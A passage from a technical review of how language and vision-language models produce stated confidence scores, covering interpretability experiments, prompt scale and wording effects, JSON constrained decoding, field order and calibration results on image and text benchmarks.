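Alternatively, the model may write whatever confidence score usually appears in that kind of place in its training text, regardless of the object.

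One number can mix all of these. Researchers try to separate them by changing something in the text or inside the network and checking whether the number changes. In the kitchen report, someone could replace "cup" with "toaster" and then let the model write the score. If the score came purely from habit, it would stay at 0.92. The studies below all examined confidence in a single answer rather than in a list of objects, and only one used images.

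### Gemma's confidence in trivia answers

The most detailed look inside a model comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on text questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. After Gemma answered each question, the researchers showed it the question and its answer again, followed by ten confidence classes from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1), and told it to name one without explaining. Gemma got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

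Each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. In this prompt, the line break right after the answer comes before any mention of confidence. If that position already holds a confidence signal that affects the final number, the model evaluated its answer before being asked to. Alternatively, the model may work out its confidence only at the colon that ends the prompt, just before it writes the confidence class.

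Kumaran and colleagues tested this by changing Gemma's activations, the vectors that each of its 62 layers passes on at each position:

- **Steering.** They averaged the activations for 25 answers with very high stated confidence, did the same for 25 with very low confidence, and took the difference. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference should reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding a small multiple of it at the line break raised Gemma's confidence on new questions, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect peaked in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect one token after the line break, or just before the answer, where the network chooses the answer's first word.
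- **Patching.** They replaced the vectors for the answer's words with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence collapsed to the lowest class. Then they restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.
- **Noising.** They left the answer alone and replaced only the activation at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident cases. This partly disrupted the stated confidence, and the same change one token later did not.
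- **Swapping.** They took the line-break activation from a question with a low-confidence answer and put it into a different question with a high-confidence answer. Confidence fell, and it rose when they did the reverse. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such effect, so the position stores something about confidence and not only the content of the answer.

The last method blocks attention, which lets one position use information from earlier ones. The researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and cut one link between positions at a time across 12 neighboring layers.

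| Link they cut | Digits that changed | Layers with the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | about 10% | none |
| From the final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Cutting the colon's link to an irrelevant position also changed about 10% of digits, so only the last two rows show a real effect. Information from the answer moves first to the line break, then to the colon some layers later.

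The line break isn't the only route. In the longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the colon had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens between them can also carry the information. When the researchers blocked attention from every later position to the last word of the answer, half of the confidence classes changed. When they exempted only the line break from this block, 20% still changed.

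Kumaran and colleagues also found that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the minimum, together explained 10.0% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%, which is strong evidence that stated confidence is not a simple readout of token probabilities.

The extra information doesn't necessarily make the stated confidence more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for the stated confidence. Some of the 38% could therefore come from things that affect the stated confidence but have little to do with correctness, such as how familiar the topic is.

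The line break played the same role on a 0 to 100 scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in another company's model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The finding partly held up in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and swapping worked as before, but noising the line break had no effect. The reasoning text also held information about confidence, especially near its end, and the model could apparently read it from there.

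### A small circuit for overconfidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that attach high numbers to wrong answers. They asked two small text models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions, and then asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer they made a second version of the conversation in which the correct answer replaced the model's own. They measured how strongly each model leaned toward high numbers just before it wrote one:

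$$L_{\text{TSLD}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} \text{logit}(c) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} \text{logit}(c)$$

The logit is the raw score that the network gives to the first token of a number, before softmax. $\mathcal{H}$ holds six high numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal{L}$ holds six low ones from 0 to 30. Changes in this measure correlated with changes in the number the model wrote, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

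In some cases the lean toward high numbers dropped sharply when the correct answer replaced the wrong one, meaning the model had been more confident in its mistake than in the truth. Zhao and colleagues kept only these cases and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop. The strongest 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least 70% of the effect on their own. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the lean. The most influential parts were mainly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions. In Qwen, only about three of the ten most important parts for confidence were also among the ten most important for recalling the fact.

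Weakening the ten parts that contributed most to confidence brought the confidence scores closer to actual accuracy on average. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results from a range of weakening strengths, and the best strength was picked using the same questions.

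A lower ECE may also just mean that the scores moved toward the model's average accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, but when they increased the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA, the ECE improved from 0.063 to 0.020 while the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger setting probably made the scores for right and wrong answers more alike.

In the control experiment that best shows what the number responds to, they replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. In their example, Qwen is asked for Henry Feilden's occupation and answers "architect".

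| Substitute for Qwen's answer | Example | Change in the lean toward high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Same answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The lean started at about 10, and every substitute nearly eliminated it. "Board game" reduced it as much as the correct answer did. Qwen's confidence number depended heavily on whether the answer was its own and hardly at all on whether it was correct. This finding covers only the cases that Zhao and colleagues selected for their sharp drops, since they excluded mistakes for which the number barely moved.

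### Signs of a habitual figure

For two other text models, the answer seemed to make little difference to the number. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers, up to 30 per trivia question, which the models had generated themselves. For each pair of answers they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible confidence scores, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

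$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the two sets are identical and at most about 0.69. For most pairs it was close to zero. Seo and colleagues counted two sets as similar if the result was at most 0.1.

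That threshold allows larger changes in the score than it seems to, so a low divergence doesn't prove that the number stayed the same. Suppose a model gives the score 9 a probability of 90% and the score 2 a probability of 10%, and a different answer changes these to 60% and 40%. The average score falls from 8.3 to 6.2, but the divergence is only 0.06. The measure also ignores how far apart the scores are, so a complete switch from 9 to 8 gives the maximum divergence of 0.69.

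Seo and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the answer with meaningless padding tokens. The models they show, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, still reported high confidence. They then trained the models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the two would get different scores. After training, confidence dropped when the answer was hidden. Gemma's AUROC on trivia questions rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and Llama's from 0.56 to 0.77, while their accuracy barely changed. The training used only about a thousand questions for each of these two models, so they may already have had most of the relevant information without using it.

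Larger commercial models can show the same pattern. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports on six frontier models that had to guess which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. In five of them, stated confidence either did not help predict whether the guess was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed clearly and consistently between models, so the number was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. This was a single, unusual task, and these models may have little basis for guessing a writer's age.

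If a model gives a confidence number out of habit, the habit must come from training. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace it there in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They used open models with public training data. For each test question, they retrieved ten training examples similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for confidence and the number the model gave. They then estimated which examples had influenced the model more by comparing gradients (the directions in which training on each text would push the model's weights).

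Examples about the subject had more influence than generic talk of confidence in about 44% of the comparisons for OLMo2-13B and about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. The OLMo2-13B figure hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the confidence number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the method measures influence on the whole exchange and is not very informative about the number in particular. Habit plausibly contributes to the number, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

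The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may strengthen the habit. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models with this training are significantly worse calibrated than the raw versions, whether or not the researchers used the chat format.

### Confidence and reasoning in vision-language models

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that used images. The researchers mainly tested Qwen3-VL and VL-Calibration, a version of Qwen3-VL trained further to produce better confidence scores. Most of the tasks were visual mathematics, such as geometry problems with diagrams. Each model described the image, reasoned to an answer, and gave its confidence from 0 to 10.

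Yang and colleagues first replaced one part of a response at a time and measured the effect using the same divergence measure as Seo and colleagues. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the divergence was at most 0.1.

| Replaced part | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

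The top row is weaker evidence than it looks that the models ignore what they say they saw, because the replacement descriptions were required to stay consistent with the image and lead to the same answer. Two accurate descriptions should produce about the same confidence. The bottom row is more worrying, because different answers to the same mathematical problem can't usually all be right.

Yang and colleagues then hid the reasoning text from the model when it produced its score, leaving the answer visible. Confidence fell a little as they hid 25%, 50% and 75% of the text, and rose again when they hid all of it. They conclude that the models make little real use of the reasoning. But confidence may also have fallen because a text with three quarters of its words missing looks garbled, while an answer with no visible reasoning looks normal.

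To summarize the effect they define a trajectory-grounding score, where "trajectory" means everything the model wrote before its confidence:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{masked}})\bigr], \qquad \mu(C) = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\, P(C = c)$$

Here $\tau$ is the model's reasoning text, $\tau_{\text{masked}}$ is the same text completely hidden, and $\mu$ is the average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive score means the model is more confident when its reasoning is visible.

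A companion measure, TGS-pair, tests whether confidence is higher for good text than for bad. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of responses that differed in one detail. In the bad version of a description, for instance, a count, a color or the identity of an object was false. TGS-pair is the average confidence in the good version minus the average confidence in the bad one. These are the averages over ten benchmarks:

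| | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

The extra training made the scores much better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it didn't make them depend more on the reasoning. The negative values mean that hiding the reasoning slightly raised confidence, which happened only after the extra training. For the 4B model, this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the untrained models, hiding everything lowered confidence by 4 to 8 points out of 100.

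A false detail lowered confidence by only 5 to 8 points on average, and false descriptions of the image had the least effect. Some of the errors were hard to spot, since the false descriptions typically differed from the correct ones in under 2% of their words. Another vision-language model identified the description containing the error about 76% of the time. On GQA, a set of questions about real-world images, false details lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence by 14 points, compared with 8 on the main benchmarks. The 14-point drop may be more relevant to a kitchen photograph.

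In the last test, Yang and colleagues examined the models' own expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in about 22% of Qwen3-VL-4B's responses and 57% of VL-Calibration-4B's. They asked for the model's confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed, with the final answer unchanged. Confidence moved by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49% for VL-Calibration, and it didn't consistently fall in either model. Confidence shouldn't always fall, though, because a recheck can confirm the answer or correct a mistake before the model reaches its answer.

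### Do these findings conflict?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer, while Seo and colleagues call it nearly independent of the answer. Their results conflict most directly in tests that removed the original answer. Gemma 3 27B dropped to the lowest confidence class when Kumaran and colleagues scrambled its answer, but the models Seo and colleagues tested stayed confident when the answer was a row of padding.

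The choice of model probably explains much of this. On trivia questions, Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so it was fairly informative about which answers were right. The two models that Seo and colleagues examined most closely scored 0.53 and 0.56, and Qwen3-VL's averages on visual mathematics were about the same. A number that barely separates right answers from wrong ones can't depend much on a good evaluation of the answer. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.65 and also stored a confidence signal at the line break. The two tests also differed in how they worded the request and removed the answer, and nobody has run both on the same model.

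The replacement answers also differed. Seo and colleagues took their alternatives for the trivia questions from the model itself, so each was an answer it might well have given. Zhao and colleagues inserted answers from outside the model, and in the cases they kept, the lean toward high numbers shrank sharply. Both results make sense if the number mainly tracks whether an answer looks like the model's own. Such an evaluation would be real but biased, because it would catch a nonsensical answer but miss a wrong one that resembles the model's own.

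Much of what Yang and colleagues found is compatible with this too. They hid the reasoning but left the question, picture and answer visible, and a model can judge an answer from those without rereading how it got there. The remaining conflict is that changing the final answer in Qwen3-VL often had little effect on the confidence. Nobody has looked inside that model for a stored signal like the one in Gemma.

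The stored signal seems to control only part of the number. Restoring the line break recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence, and cutting its links changed roughly one digit in ten more than the control did. These effects are clear, but small enough that the number could still be mostly a habitual level that the answer shifts up or down a little.

An object report resembles the trivia experiments in that each name is short, the number follows almost immediately, and the mark between them could play the same role as Gemma's line break. But a model writing a list can also draw on the scores it has already given, and it has to compare each name with a picture. The prompt asks for the scores at the start, so the model has that instruction while it chooses the names. Kumaran and colleagues used that order when they first collected Gemma's answers, and token probability explained 4.9%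 of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 8.4% when Gemma rated the same answers afterwards.

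## How the request shapes the numbers

Anyone who asks a model to list objects with confidence scores chooses a scale, a wording and an output format, often without noticing. Each choice can change the scores for the same photograph. Nearly all the experiments below used text questions, so the size of these effects on object lists is mostly a guess.

### A handful of favorite numbers

Dai and Wang tested six models on three sets of text-only questions: 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Each prompt asked for an answer and then for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible scores, and its three most common scores accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers.

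| Model | Commonest score | Share of answers with that score | Correct at that score | Share with the three commonest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |

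Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence score of 100 on more than two thirds of the questions and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all the questions, so a score of 100 was almost no help in predicting whether a particular answer was right.

Between 89% and 97% of each model's scores were multiples of five. For two of the open models, Dai and Wang also examined the five most likely tokens where the model writes its score, and multiples of five accounted for more than 92% of the probability. They suspect that models favor round numbers because round numbers are common in training text. The probabilities fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the preference had another cause.

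Small models can bunch their scores even more tightly. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on factual and mathematical questions. Of 15,000 replies, 13,121 gave a score of 90 or higher.

If a model scored objects the way GPT-5.2 scored its answers, raising an object report's confidence cutoff from 95 to 96 would remove 42% of the objects, while many other changes to the cutoff would have no effect.

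### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang then varied the scale, from 0–5 up to 0–100. To compare scales they used meta-d′, a measure that psychologists developed to study how well people can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. It starts by choosing a threshold, here 0.9 or 0.95 of the top score, and counting every score above it as "high confidence". Let $H_2$ be the share of right answers with high confidence and $F_2$ the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then

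$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_2) - \Phi^{-1}(F_2)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a model has high confidence in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. If it had high confidence in 80% of its wrong answers too, its meta-d′ would be zero, regardless of its accuracy.

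| Scale | Average meta-d′ | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.13 |

The ECE column covers the six main models, and the meta-d′ column adds a seventh, Llama-3-8B. Every model did best on the 0–20 scale by both measures, and accuracy on the questions changed by less than one point. The gain was small for the strongest model, GPT-5.2, whose meta-d′ rose from 1.84 on the 0–100 scale to 1.92 on the 0–20 scale.

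The shorter scale probably helped because it spread the scores out. On MMLU, multiples of five fell from 94% of GPT-5.2's scores to 61%, and the entropy of its scores rose from the equivalent of about three equally common values to about seven. The advantage of the 0–20 scale was the same size when Dai and Wang added randomness to the output and when they told the model to act as a calibrated forecaster. It also remained when the bottom of the scale meant certainty and the top meant none. GPT-5.2 performed nearly as well on this reversed scale as on the normal one, so it was following the meaning of the endpoints and not just reproducing digits it tends to produce.

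Unusual ranges worked badly. When the scale ran from 60 ("no confidence") to 100, the models didn't spread their scores over the new range, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's scores lay clearly outside the range, and most scores were still multiples of five.

The sensitivity results deserve caution for two reasons. First, the threshold affects the scales unequally. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top score counts as high confidence, which may partly explain why those scales did worse. Second, some of the published figures are inconsistent. By Dai and Wang's numbers, Gemini gave 100 to about six in ten of its wrong answers. A right answer can at best tie with a wrong one that scored 100, so Gemini's AUROC can't have been higher than about 0.64 on any of the three benchmarks, yet they report an average of 0.79. The clustering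 doesn't depend on these calculations, and other studies have found it too. The evidence for the 0–20 scale is weaker. That scale is easy to try for an object report, but nobody seems to have tested it with images.

Studies of vision-language models use different confidence scales. Yang and colleagues used 0 to 10 and Zhang used 0 to 100, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Wording and type of answer

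Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The results should agree if all three reflect the same underlying level of confidence. They decided in advance to count a rank correlation of at least 0.60 as agreement. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass.

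This is partly because nearly all the confidence scores lie between 90 and 100, and scores in such a narrow range can't correlate strongly with anything. But the models' choices to pass also contradicted their confidence scores. A right answer gained 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering gains $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, so a model should answer whenever $p$ is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had given a confidence of 90 or more.

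Larger models seem to give more stable confidence scores, at least when only the phrasing of the request changes. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a confidence between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This was an easier test than the one Ghosh and colleagues ran, since both requests used the same scale and asked for the same kind of reply. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which varied both the phrasing and the range, also found that larger models gave more stable scores. There is less evidence for images, but *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tried three wordings on foggy images and found that changing the wording shifted the scores overall but did not make them track accuracy.

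### Asking for several guesses

A score for one answer gives the model no reason to consider what else the answer might be. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, borrowed a remedy from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives first. They asked models for one, two or four guesses, each with a probability, and took the guess with the highest probability as the answer. The request for four, which *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) reprints, begins "Provide your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct". These are the ECE results for GPT-4:

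| Questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

Asking GPT-4 for four guesses greatly improved its calibration where it had been overconfident and slightly worsened it on trivia, where it was already well calibrated. The scores didn't become consistently better at separating wrong answers from right ones, so the request probably mainly lowered the scores.

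*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) attributes the benefit of asking for several guesses to a kind of normalization, in which the guesses have to share one total. But the request doesn't make the model keep to that total. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, give an example in which two rival answers total 110%.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured what confidence scores add up to when a model rates competing answers separately. The researchers showed six open models the four options of MMLU questions one at a time and asked how confident they were that each was correct. The four scores should sum to 100%, but when each option appeared as the model's own answer, they summed to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. When the user appeared to have suggested the option, the range was 135% to 243%.

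Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suspect that models lean toward any claim they are shown if they know little about it. In their example, a model that doesn't know when an actor was born might give 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990. They tested the idea by having Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ten scores often added up to more than 1, and the sum was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. The experiment measured confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not from numbers the model wrote.

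Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct a score by dividing it by the total for all the competing claims whenever that total is above 1. If a model gives "cup" 0.9, "mug" 0.6 and "bowl" 0.3 for the same object, the total is 1.8 and the corrected score for "cup" is 0.5. Overlapping names such as "cup" and "mug" would make the corrected scores too low, so they use a second model to judge whether the claims contradict one another, and give less weight to those that don't.

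Wang, Ma and Liu told the model to list every possible answer, add "None of the above" where the list could not be complete, and make the probabilities sum to 1. With GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice questions, the ECE fell from 0.263 for a single stated confidence to 0.178 for two guesses and 0.136 for the full distribution, while the AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.734 and 0.760. When they dropped the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, the ECE rose to 0.223 and the AUROC fell to 0.680. On open-ended questions the requirement also improved calibration, but the AUROC was slightly better without it.

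For photographs, the rule suits only competing names for one object, not a report listing several objects. For example, a user could ask what the object on the counter is and get "cup 0.6, mug 0.3, something else 0.1". The nearest text counterpart to an object report is a prompt in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), which asks for the most likely answers to a question with several correct ones, and a two-decimal confidence for each.

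### What a JSON schema does

Programs that use object reports often want them in JSON:

```json
{"objects": [
  {"name": "refrigerator", "score": 0.98},
  {"name": "table", "score": 0.95}
]}
```

A developer can ask for this format in the prompt and hope that the model complies. The stricter way is to supply a schema, a formal description of the fields and their types, and let the software enforce it while the model writes. This is called constrained decoding. For the example above it works like this:

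1. At the start, the software allows only the characters that open the list and the first "name" field.
2. Inside the quotation marks it allows any text, so the model chooses "refrigerator" freely.
3. After the name, it allows only the "score" field.
4. After that it allows only characters that can form a number.
5. Once the number is complete, it allows either another object or the end of the list.

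Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out the arithmetic. At each step the software gives every forbidden token a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1 again:

$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s)$$

Here $V_C$ is the set of allowed tokens, $P(s_t)$ is the model's own probability for the next token given everything before it, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if not.

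A schema that requires a numeric score can turn doubt into a number. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives "unclear" a probability of 0.30, "0.9" a probability of 0.35, "0.8" a probability of 0.21 and "0.5" a probability of 0.14. If the schema rules out "unclear", the other three probabilities are scaled up to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The most likely reply is 0.9, and the user never learns that "unclear" was nearly as likely. In each of Zhang's tests, between 4% and 11% of the replies contained no number, typically because the model had written something like "somewhat confident". Zhang dropped those replies, but a schema that required a number would have made the model produce one. A schema can leave room for doubt by allowing an empty value, though the open-weight models in Usman's text experiments did not use that option.

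Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat free writing across their eleven open models when the prompt and required format were the same. They argue that most of the drop in answer quality in earlier tests came from comparing different prompts and formats. On a task of joining the last letters of names, for example, constrained decoding raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. These were text tasks, and the researchers measured accuracy, not confidence.

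The proof that constraints do no harm also assumes that the correct answer fits the schema. That assumption fails if the schema requires exactly five objects when only four are visible, or if it limits names to a fixed list that lacks "kettle" when the photograph shows one.

Providers' assurances cover a reply's format, but not whether its content is correct. According to *Think Inside the JSON* (2025), OpenAI lets developers supply a schema through its programming interface and assures them that the reply will conform to it. A conforming reply can still list a toaster at 0.95 in a kitchen without one. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this difference with food orders, where a valid reply could still include an item nobody had ordered, and found that a schema had little effect on accuracy. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, got 83.0% of orders right with only a prompt and 81.3% with a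 schema, while Llama-3.1-8B got 31.7% and 36.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores valid form and correct values separately. It compares list values position by position, so it marks correct object names wrong when they appear in a different position from the reference. Anyone who grades object reports this way should sort or match the names first.

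Constrained decoding also alters the token probabilities that some developers use in place of written scores. In the toy example, the model gave "0.9" a probability of 0.35, but a program that read the probability after masking would find 0.50. *Native Association* (2026), which describes a vision-language model that reads sports players' shirt numbers, avoids this by passing the finished text through the model again without the constraint. It then takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each field. The extra pass takes about 150 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the time the model took to write the text.

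### Name first or score first

These two entries contain the same information, and a program would treat them identically:

```json
{"name": "cup", "score": 0.92}
{"score": 0.92, "name": "cup"}
```

The model writes from left to right, so in the top line it has already written "cup" when it produces 0.92, while in the bottom line it writes 0.92 before any name. "Cup" may already be the likely name at that point, but nothing guarantees that the number applies to it. The number could even affect which object the model names next.

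*CALIBER* makes the same distinction for questions. A confidence stated before the answer estimates $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question})$, the chance that the model will get this question right. A confidence stated afterwards can estimate $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, reasoning, answer})$, the chance that this particular answer is right. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that a trained confidence predictor that runs before the model answers must give every answer to the same question the same score. A score-first format also keeps the model from using the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found just after the answer in Gemma.

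Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models to state their confidence before answering and again afterwards. In nearly every setting, the later score was better calibrated and better at predicting whether the answer was right, but the gains were generally modest. They were largest in mathematics and smaller for factual recall, which is probably closer to naming an object. Kale requested the two scores separately, not as fields in one JSON reply.

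Developers who want the name before the score may have to force that order. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of models that grade students' work, named the last field "3_Confidence" so that the leading number would keep it after the grade and the justification. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) also sets the order, but in a separate checking step. For each field of a finished reply, the model must argue why the value might be wrong before it gives a score.

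The clearest measurement of the effect of field order comes from diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. *DConstrain* (2026) tested two of them on 2,495 tasks that required structured output. When the models could fill the fields in any order, not just the schema's, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.6% for LLaDA2.2 and from 37.3% to 81.6% for DiffusionGemma. A fixed order can evidently lower accuracy, but the mechanism may not carry over to models that write from left to right, and the study didn't cover confidence scores.

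Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for object reports, which would compare ECE and AUROC on the same photographs when the name comes first and when the score comes first. For now, the reasons for putting the name first are that the model writes from left to right, so the score can then depend on the name, and that Kale found modest gains on text.

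## How well stated confidence matches accuracy, compared with token probability

*Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024), one of the earliest tests of stated confidence on photographs, used only 39 private photographs from four Japanese cities. In December 2023, it tested GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision on deliberately hard questions, such as how many birds were in a flock, and requested a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with an average confidence of 62.6%, while Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time with an average confidence of 88.4%. In a picture of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini two, both with 100% confidence.

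With so few questions, each answer changes the accuracy by about 2.5 points, so GPT-4V's 11-point gap could be largely due to chance, but Gemini's 38-point gap is too large for that.

### Ten models on images, video and mathematics

The study by Xuan and colleagues is much larger, with main results covering ten models in three categories. Instruct models, such as GPT-4.1, are trained mostly to follow instructions. Text-reasoning models, such as o1, work through a problem in words before they answer. Visual-reasoning models also use the image as they reason, and the study included only two, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers told every model to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

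The four kinds of task were college-level questions about images (MMMU-Pro), questions about videos, short factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA), and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision). Each cell below gives accuracy followed by ECE.

| Model | Category | MMMU-Pro | Visual SimpleQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | visual reasoning | 73.7%, 0.047 | 73.6%, 0.085 | 56.0%, 0.111 |
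| o4-mini | visual reasoning | 68.7%, 0.174 | 66.5%, 0.069 | 52.4%, 0.327 |
| o1 | text reasoning | 70.4%, 0.245 | 70.6%, 0.145 | 51.0%, 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | instruct | 65.0%, 0.321 | 67.1%, 0.275 | 43.0%, 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | instruct | 53.8%, 0.392 | 49.6%, 0.371 | 40.8%, 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | instruct | 38.7%, 0.496 | 32.2%, 0.252 | 24.9%, 0.660 |

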